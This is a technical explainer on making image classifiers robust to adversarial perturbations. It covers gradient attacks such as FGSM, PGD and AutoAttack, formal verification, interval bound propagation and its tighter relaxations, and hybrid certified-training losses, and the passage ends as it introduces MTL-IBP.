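# Using bounds from formal verification to strengthen adversarial training

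## Adversarial attacks, formal verification and the worst-case loss

Adversarial training and formal verification both address the fact that a neural network that classifies an image correctly will often misclassify a copy with imperceptible changes. Adversarial training searches for such copies while the network is learning and trains on them. Formal verification tries to prove that no such copy exists within stated limits for a trained network. Attacks require little enough computation to run on large networks, but they can't prove that a network is robust. Verifiers can, but they often run out of time. Since the late 2010s, researchers have combined the two approaches, mostly by adding bounds computed by verification algorithms to the training objective, where they can help even if no proof is ever completed. Adversarial training and formal verification both concern the worst loss a network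 can incur near a given input.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the score of the correct class y is well above the rest. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead held the parameters fixed and optimised the image, searching for the smallest change that would make the network predict a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

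Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Random sampling therefore almost never finds the inputs that cause these failures, and ordinary testing will not reveal them.

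*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to small input changes that add up. If a unit sums n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average magnitude m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. Each pixel changes by only ε, but an image has thousands of pixels, and every shift increases the sum.

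A precise question about robustness must specify which changes the attacker may make. The usual perturbation region contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most a radius ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value may change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. This region is a stand-in for the set of images that look the same to a person, chosen because it is easy to compute with.

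### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of robust training into one formula. Write S for the set of permitted changes δ. The training problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss at one input, and the outer minimum is over the parameters, to make that loss as small as possible on average over the data. The maximum is inside the minimum because the attacker knows the parameters and chooses a change after they are set. If the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no permitted change to that input can alter the prediction.

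In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, an attack searches for damaging changes, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximiser, and neither condition holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

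### Attacks: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear in the input, and it is the best possible attack for logistic regression. For deeper networks it is an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training on MNIST, the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This was encouraging, though the test used the same attack as the training.

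Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back into the perturbation region if a step leaves it. The search usually starts at a random point in the region, and an attacker with more time can restart it from other random points.

Mądry and colleagues showed how much the extra steps matter with a network they trained using seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, though only the attacker's effort had changed. They also found that networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius had no resistance to PGD.

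Mądry and colleagues thought that a better search would not bring the number down much further, at least for attacks that use only gradients. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. The clustering suggests that such points are hard for PGD to find, but it doesn't rule them out.

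Later work gave reason for caution about PGD itself. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of failure. One is the fixed step size. The other is a quirk of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss: if a network multiplies all its scores by a large constant, its predictions stay the same but the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks:

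- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot flatten;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores and no gradients.

A test image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks in the suite fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published networks without tuning it to any of them. Measured accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but from 66.9% to 26.93% for another defence. AutoAttack became a standard test, and by 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to assess more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable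 Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, however, and adding another attack could lower the measured accuracy further.

### Verification

A verifier approaches the perturbation region from the other side. For each rival class i it considers the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of class i, and asks how small that margin can get:

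$$\min_{x' \in \text{region}} \big(f_y(x') - f_i(x')\big).$$

If the minimum is positive for every rival class, no input in the region changes the prediction. This proof covers all attacks within the region, including those not yet invented.

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on this minimum. It replaces the set of states the network can reach with a larger set that is easier to handle (the version that needs the least compute carries an interval for each unit through the network). A positive lower bound proves that the network is robust, but a negative one is inconclusive, since the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. A complete verifier always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time.

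A toy network makes the difference concrete. Most of the networks at issue here use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Let the input be one number x that the attacker may set anywhere from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

$$1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

This equals 1.5 − |x|, so the true minimum is 0.5 and the prediction is robust. A crude verifier that bounds each ReLU separately gets a maximum of 1 for each, so its lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is sound but too loose to prove robustness, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which no input can produce.

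Branch and bound removes the slack by dividing the problem. If we split the toy region at x = 0, ReLU(−x) is zero on the right half, so the same crude method now gives a bound of 0.5 there. The left half works out the same way, which completes the proof. For ReLU networks in general, *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes picking a unit and treating its positive and negative cases as separate subproblems. The algorithm computes a lower bound for each part, discards the part if the bound is positive, and splits it again otherwise. It also tries concrete inputs, which an ordinary attack can supply, and stops if one of them has a negative margin. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this scheme.

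The procedure must end, because once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on that part of the region and a linear program finds the exact minimum. But with n undecided ReLUs, there may be as many as 2ⁿ parts to check.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this difficulty belongs to the problem and not just to one algorithm. They showed how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, and let one ReLU compute, for each clause,

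$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the conditions q holds and 0 if none does. The sum of the outputs for all the clauses can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether a network can produce a given output would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly, and no one has found a method that does.

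The original proof had gaps, including one in the step that forces continuous inputs to behave like zeros and ones. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete. Their argument also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing the on/off state of every ReLU, because once those states are fixed, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

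All of this concerns the worst case over networks, but some networks are much easier to verify than others. Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier tools had managed 10 to 20 hidden units. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe hard cases as often infeasible with reasonable computing resources. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time. The way a network is trained affects how hard it is to verify, and certified training uses this to make verification easier.

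### Two bounds on one loss

Attacks and verifiers can now go into a single statement. Let x_adv be the input an attack returns, and let m̲ be the list of lower bounds on the margins that a verifier computes. Then

$$L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \text{region}} L\big(f(x'), y\big) \;\le\; L\big(-\underline{m},\, y\big).$$

The left inequality holds because x_adv is one of the inputs included in the maximum. The right inequality holds because cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores and rises as the correct class's margin over any other class shrinks. Computing it from margins smaller than any real input can produce therefore gives a loss at least as high as the true worst case. In the toy network, which has two classes, the loss at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)). An attack that stops early at x = 0.6 finds a loss of 0.34, while the true worst case is 0.47.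 The crude verifier's bound gives 0.97, which would normally indicate a wrong prediction.

Robust accuracy, like the worst-case loss, can be bounded from both sides. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the prediction correct over the whole perturbation region. The true robust accuracy usually can't be computed, but it lies between the last two. Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run as well as on the network. For example, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a weaker method on the unresolved images, and counted any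 that remained unresolved as failures.

Most experiments in this field use a few small image datasets. Besides CIFAR-10, these include CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Work on certified training often uses CNN-7, a plain convolutional network with seven layers, while work on adversarial training often uses PreActResNet18, which has 18 layers with shortcut connections between them.

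### Why neither bound is enough

An attack can miss a failure even in a small network. In an MNIST example from Gowal and colleagues, PGD ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts and failed to find an altered copy of an eight that the network misclassified. Exhaustive search of the same region found one that the network classified as a two. Training on the lower bound alone corrects only the failures that the attack can find, and the loss does not distinguish a network without failures from one whose failures are hard to reach by gradient.

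The upper bound has the opposite fault. In the toy network, training on the crude bound would shrink the weights of both ReLUs to guard against their being fully on together, which never happens. The network would lose useful capacity as a result. In a real network, each layer adds more of these impossible cases.

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* shows both faults at small scale. It compares two similar convolutional networks trained on MNIST at radius 0.1, one on PGD examples and the other on interval bounds.

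| Training on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy (interval bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 99.15% | about 97% | 0% |
| Interval bounds | 94.85% | 92.21% | 90.33% |

These two measurements place the true robust accuracy of the network trained on attacks only somewhere between 0% and about 97%. The interval bounds become informative only at radii below 0.001, a hundredth of the radius of interest. Training on the bounds narrows this range to at most two percentage points, but the resulting network is less accurate on unaltered images and under PGD.

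Training for certified robustness raises the error on unaltered images much more on harder data than on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a perturbation radius of only 1/255. Networks misclassified 48.84% of unaltered images after ordinary training, 51.52% after adversarial training, and 84.04% after training on interval bounds, which gave a certified accuracy of about 6%. Losses that combine the lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss aim to raise certified accuracy while misclassifying fewer unaltered images. How well they can work depends first on how tight the upper bound is and how much computation it takes.

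## Computing bounds over a region of inputs

A verifier that runs at every training step has to be fast, so certified training uses incomplete verifiers. The fastest one encloses the network's reachable hidden states in a box, storing one interval for each unit and ignoring how the units vary together.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) begins with the perturbation region, which is already a box: pixel i lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. The algorithm passes this box through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, Wz + b. If the incoming box has centre μ and radius r, the outgoing box has

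$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre moves exactly as an ordinary input would. The radius needs absolute values because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction does most harm. A unit with weights 3 and −2, on inputs that can each move by 1, can move by 5. ReLUs are simpler. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval:

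$$[\,l,\,u\,] \;\longrightarrow\; [\,\mathrm{ReLU}(l),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(u)\,].$$

The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

Each step gives the exact range of a single unit when the inputs to that step really do fill a box. After the first layer they usually don't, and the errors start there. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]:

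$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 2), \quad z = h_1 - h_2 + 3.5.$$

Here z is the margin. Neither sum inside a ReLU can fall below zero, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The x₁ terms then cancel, leaving z = 2x₂ + 3.5. The true minimum is 1.5, at x₂ = −1, so the prediction is robust.

IBP starts with centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). After the first layer the centre is (2, 2) and the radius is (2, 2), so each hidden unit lies in [0, 4]. The last layer has weights 1 and −1, which gives a centre of 2 − 2 + 3.5 = 3.5 and a radius of 2 + 2 = 4. IBP's interval for the margin is therefore [−0.5, 7.5], while the true range is [1.5, 5.5]. Because IBP's lower limit is negative, it fails to certify the prediction, even though the prediction is robust.

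The value −0.5 corresponds to the hidden state h₁ = 0, h₂ = 4. The first requires x₁ = −1 and the second requires x₁ = 1, so no input produces both. IBP allows the combination because it keeps only the range of each hidden unit and ignores that both depend on x₁. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) points out that interval bounds generally don't correspond to any specific perturbation. An attack, by contrast, always returns an actual input.

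The proof succeeds if the region is split at x₁ = 0. On the left half, each hidden unit lies in [0, 3], so z is at least 0 − 3 + 3.5 = 0.5. On the right half, each lies in [1, 4], so z is at least 1 − 4 + 3.5 = 0.5. Branch and bound automates such splits. The choice of split matters, because splitting at x₂ = 0 instead leaves the bound at −0.5 on the half where x₂ is negative, since x₁ still covers its full range there.

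### Linear relaxations

A tighter method passes linear functions of the input, instead of fixed numbers, through the network. In the example network, it stores h₁ as x₁ + x₂ + 2 and h₂ as x₁ − x₂ + 2. When the last layer subtracts one from the other, x₁ cancels, and the method finds the exact minimum of 1.5 without splitting.

The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input v has a range [l, u] that includes both negative and positive values. Such a ReLU is not a linear function over its range, so the method traps it between two straight lines:

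$$\lambda v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Methods differ in the slope λ of the lower line. CROWN, which is mathematically the same as DeepPoly, sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. DeepZ makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Using both lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, encloses the graph in a triangle, the tightest convex shape for one ReLU considered alone.

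These lines can make the bound much tighter. In the earlier toy network, the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1], and bounding each ReLU by its maximum gave a lower bound of −0.5. The upper lines are (1 + x)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). They sum to 1 for every x, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

When each unstable ReLU is relaxed to a triangle, finding the smallest possible margin becomes a linear program. Solving one for each image and each rival class would be far too slow for training. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, instead used the dual, a maximisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They showed that the dual has almost the same structure as backpropagation, so fixing its free variables and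 running a single backward pass gives a sound bound without a solver. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST this way, and its error at radius 0.1 was provably below 5.8%.

CROWN's tighter bounds take longer to compute. CROWN needs the limits l and u for each ReLU before it can draw the lines, and it finds them by working back to the input from every layer, so its computation time grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate limits from IBP and uses CROWN only for the final bound, so its computation time grows in proportion to depth. Gowal and colleagues timed several training methods on a small MNIST network. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, and two minutes for an extended version of Wong and Kolter's method.

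### Training on the bound

IBP training turns bounds into a loss by giving the correct class the lowest score the bounds allow and every other class the highest, then computing cross-entropy from these scores. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example network, the loss is 0.20 at the true minimum margin of 1.5 and 0.97 at IBP's bound of −0.5. Gradient descent can lower this upper bound directly because every step of the computation has a usable gradient.

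Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound with little extra computation by merging the last layer with the margin calculation. Suppose a hidden unit h lies in [0, 4], the correct class scores 2h and a rival scores h. Bounding the two scores separately gives a worst-case margin of 0 − 4 = −4. Subtracting the weights first gives a margin of h, which is at least 0. In their tests, merging them gave a small but consistent improvement.

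Others had already studied the core of this approach, but Gowal and colleagues found that applying it without further care gave unstable results. They made it work mainly through a gradual schedule. Their loss was

$$\kappa\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + (1-\kappa)\, L\big(-\underline{m}, y\big),$$

with κ the weight on the ordinary loss and m̲ the lower bounds on the margins. Training starts at κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then raises ε slowly to the target radius and lowers κ, typically to 1/2. Their experiments without the schedule for ε showed that it was necessary. The final training radius could also exceed the radius of interest. For MNIST at radius 0.1, for example, they trained at 0.2.

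The method reduced the best verified error (the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly) from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Among the settings tested, Wong and Kolter's approach still had the lowest verified error only on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255.

IBP is very loose on most networks, but training with it found parameters for which it was nearly exact. For the MNIST network at radius 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, barely above the 8.05% that an exact solver obtained. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96% at radius 8/255. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver 49.98%.

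Kaulen and colleagues recount that the original schedule raised ε over hundreds of passes through the data. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it by using a special initialisation, additional regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. CROWN-IBP training starts with the tighter bound and moves to plain IBP as ε rises. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, though the leading methods now combine it with attacks.

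### Why looser bounds often train better

The continued use of IBP in training is surprising, because tighter bounds are better for verifying a finished network. According to De Palma, branch-and-bound verifiers use the tighter methods, while training uses IBP. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) to find out why. One of them, hBox, keeps exact linear expressions where ReLUs are stable and uses plain intervals where they are not.

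They measured how tight each relaxation was on a normally trained MNIST network by computing the share of images the relaxation could certify at every radius and taking the area under the resulting curve. They then trained new convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
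|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the best result in both settings. Across six combinations of dataset and network, the only exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, where CROWN-IBP did slightly better (41.1% to 40.4%).

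On MNIST, training with hBox gave lower certified accuracy than training with IBP because gradient descent failed to find better parameters that existed. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. Certifying the IBP-trained network with hBox would therefore give a certified accuracy of at least 86.8%, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%.

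Jovanović and colleagues attributed the failure to discontinuity and sensitivity. Their example of discontinuity has an input x in [−1, 1], a single parameter w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN uses a line to bound the ReLU from below. When w is zero or negative, the line is flat and the bound on the output is 1. When w is positive, the line has slope 1 and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. The gradient before the jump doesn't reflect this drop, so an optimiser can step across it and fail to get back. The hBox bound is discontinuous at a different point, where a ReLU becomes stable and an exact expression replaces its interval.

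Sensitivity concerns how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose we shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient. Under IBP, every bound remains piecewise linear in δ. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope u/(u − l), a ratio in which both parts depend on δ, and each further layer combines many such ratios. The bounds become quotients of polynomials, whose degree in the worst case can reach

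$$2\cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1}$$

for layers of width M, where B is one less than the number of ReLU layers. With two ReLU layers of 100 units, this is already 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

The table fits this account, but it can't establish a cause because the five relaxations differ in several ways at once. A more controlled experiment deliberately widened IBP's intervals, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped but never exceeded that constant. With the constant set to 1, the constant version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps did slightly better, at 81.8%, because its bounds were tighter. The version with the most jumps reached only 57.0%, although its bounds were also tighter than the constant version's. Discontinuity alone can therefore lower certified accuracy, at least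 when there are enough jumps.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tight relaxations. For instance, keeping CROWN's lower line at slope 1 removes the jumps caused by switching lines, but it creates new ones where a ReLU becomes inactive for every input in the region. Removing those as well makes the bound much looser. None of their modified relaxations gave better training results than IBP.

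Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the relaxations alone and changed the loss surface. They replaced the loss at parameters θ with its average over random nearby parameters:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

Averaging turns a jump into a slope and makes local minima shallower. The amount of smoothing, σ, matters because too little leaves bad minima in place and too much flattens the good ones. If tight relaxations perform worse than IBP because of discontinuity and sensitivity, smoothing should help them outperform it.

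One way to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss is to add random changes to the parameters and subtract the same changes, compare the losses at each pair of points, and combine the differences. The table gives the certified accuracy of small three-layer networks trained this way and with ordinary gradients, all checked by the same complete verifier.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
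|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, ordinary gradients | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
| CROWN, ordinary gradients | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |
| IBP, smoothed | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
| CROWN, smoothed | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |

IBP gave the best results in every setting with ordinary gradients, but CROWN did with smoothing. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss surface explains much of the paradox. At the two larger radii, however, smoothed CROWN beat smoothed IBP by less than half a point and remained well below ordinary IBP training. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide. The estimated gradients are also crude, since 256 samples cover only a tiny part of the parameter space, which may be why smoothing made IBP worse throughout.

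A version that needs less computation averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the parameters. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a five-layer network, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. IBP reached 45.36%, so CROWN was well ahead even without smoothing, and the paradox does not hold for every network and radius. Balauca and colleagues expected tightness to matter more in deeper networks, where approximation errors compound. They could not test this on CNN-7, the usual seven-layer network, because CROWN's bounds required too much computation. The best method in their comparison, which mixes IBP with attacks, reached 63.24% on CNN-7, while smoothed CROWN reached 59.34% on a wider five-layer network.

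### What interval analysis can certify

Better optimisation helps only if a suitable network exists, so researchers have also studied which functions a network can compute while its interval bounds remain accurate. An early theorem showed that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so that IBP's bounds, on every box of inputs, are within that tolerance of the true ones. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, note that the same follows for all strictly tighter relaxations. However, the theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the network and doesn't show that training would find it.

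Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed a limit of IBP using three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. For every point to be robust up to the halfway marks at −1 and 1, the network's output must be positive between the marks and negative just outside them, so by continuity it is zero at both. They proved that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, IBP's output range for some interval strictly between them includes that value. Any ReLU network that meets the robustness requirement, whatever its size or shape, therefore has an interval inside (−1, 1) whose IBP range includes zero, although the network's output is positive throughout that interval.

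Mirman and colleagues offered the result as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy above 95%, but that seems too strong. The impossibility depends on certifying regions right up to the point where they touch. If we require robustness to only 99% of the distance at which they touch, the approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists. Real images in different classes are usually much further apart than the radii in these experiments.

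Their result for networks with one hidden layer does not require the regions to touch. If points are spaced two units apart with alternating classes, and the required certified radius α is at most 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. For α = 0.5, that is nine points. A network with one hidden layer that is truly robust on these points always exists, so the limitation comes entirely from IBP.

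Tighter relaxations have limits too. Baader and colleagues studied which piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent so that a relaxation's bounds are exact on every box. In one variable, IBP can give exact bounds for every monotonic function, but not for |x|. CROWN and the triangle relaxation can also handle convex functions such as |x|. In two variables, Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box, even under the triangle relaxation. For example, when both inputs are in [0, 1], the natural network y + ReLU(x − y) has a true maximum of 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2 and plain IBP gives 2. Exact bounds on such functions require a relaxation that treats several units jointly, or a verifier that splits the region.

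Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training of a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer reaches zero robust training error with high probability if ε is small enough. Above that threshold, their proof gives no guarantee at any width. The analysis covers only two classes and a network in which only the first layer is trained, so it differs from practical training.

### How interval training over-regularises

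Training with interval bounds lowers the accuracy of the networks people use in practice, even when no impossibility theorem applies. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses this loss of accuracy using propagation tightness, the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. A value of 1 means IBP is exact. In the worked network, the true range of the margin has width 4 and IBP's has width 8, so the tightness is 0.5.

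The mathematics is clearest for networks without ReLUs, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. The radii of the true box and of IBP's box are then

$$r_{\text{true}} = \big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = \big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\varepsilon.$$

The true radius is computed by multiplying the matrices and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. In the worked network, x₁ contributes +1 to the margin through h₁ and −1 through h₂. Its true effect is zero, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 2. For x₂, both contributions are +1, so IBP's total of 2 is correct.

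With two layers, IBP is exact only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. This is a severe restriction. When all the weights are nonzero and the product of the two weight matrices is 10 × 10, the designer can freely choose the signs of only 19 of its 100 entries, and those determine the rest. The conditions are stricter for deeper networks.

A freshly initialised network is far from meeting them. Mao and colleagues proved that tightness at initialisation shrinks with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. It is about 0.056 for a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units. They also proved that IBP training increases tightness under certain conditions on the gradients. For ReLU networks, they measured a local version of tightness, based on how fast the two boxes grow around a particular image.

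Training on the bound thus penalises cancellation, even where cancellation is harmless. In the worked network, it would shrink the weights from x₁ to both hidden units. This would do no damage if the margin were the only output, but if another class's score depended on h₁ + h₂, which equals 2x₁ + 4, it would remove information used to compute that score. Real networks often reuse hidden units in this way.

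On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, IBP training greatly reduced clean accuracy compared with adversarial training. At radius 2/255, clean accuracy was 63.0% with IBP training and 81.2% with adversarial training, while tightness was 0.803 and 0.001, respectively. At 8/255, IBP training raised tightness to 0.977, which is almost exact, but clean accuracy was 42.2%, against 69.3% for adversarial training.

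Architecture affects how much regularisation is needed. In networks with 3 to 13 layers trained by IBP, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers and then fell, although one would normally expect a deeper network to fit its training data better. Widening the network steadily raised certified training accuracy, with diminishing returns. Widening brought little gain on test images. Doubling the width of CNN-7 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at a perturbation radius of 2/255 but lowered it slightly at 8/255.

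High tightness is not necessary for a proof when the final verifier is stronger than IBP. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a weak regulariser during adversarial training. On the same four-layer network at 2/255, its tightness was 0.033, but a complete verifier certified 62.0% of test images, against 51.3% for pure IBP training. Clean accuracy with IBP-R was 78.2%. At 8/255, pure IBP training did better, with 31.0% certified against 27.9% for IBP-R. The useful amount of interval regularisation therefore depends on the radius, and pure IBP training applies too much of it at small radii.

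## Combining attacks and bounds in one training loss

A hybrid loss combines an attack's result with a bound over a region, to regularise less than pure IBP training. A coefficient usually sets how much the bound counts. The simplest hybrid losses average the attack's result and the bound. Others apply the attack and the bound to different parts of the input region or to different layers of the network.

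### Averaging an attack and a bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues studied three such averages in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). As before, x_adv is the input an attack returns and m̲ is the list of lower bounds on the margins, here from IBP. Let m_adv be the list of margins at x_adv, L_adv the loss at x_adv, and L_ver the loss computed from m̲. The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1 and stays fixed during training.

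MTL-IBP averages the losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ver}}.$$

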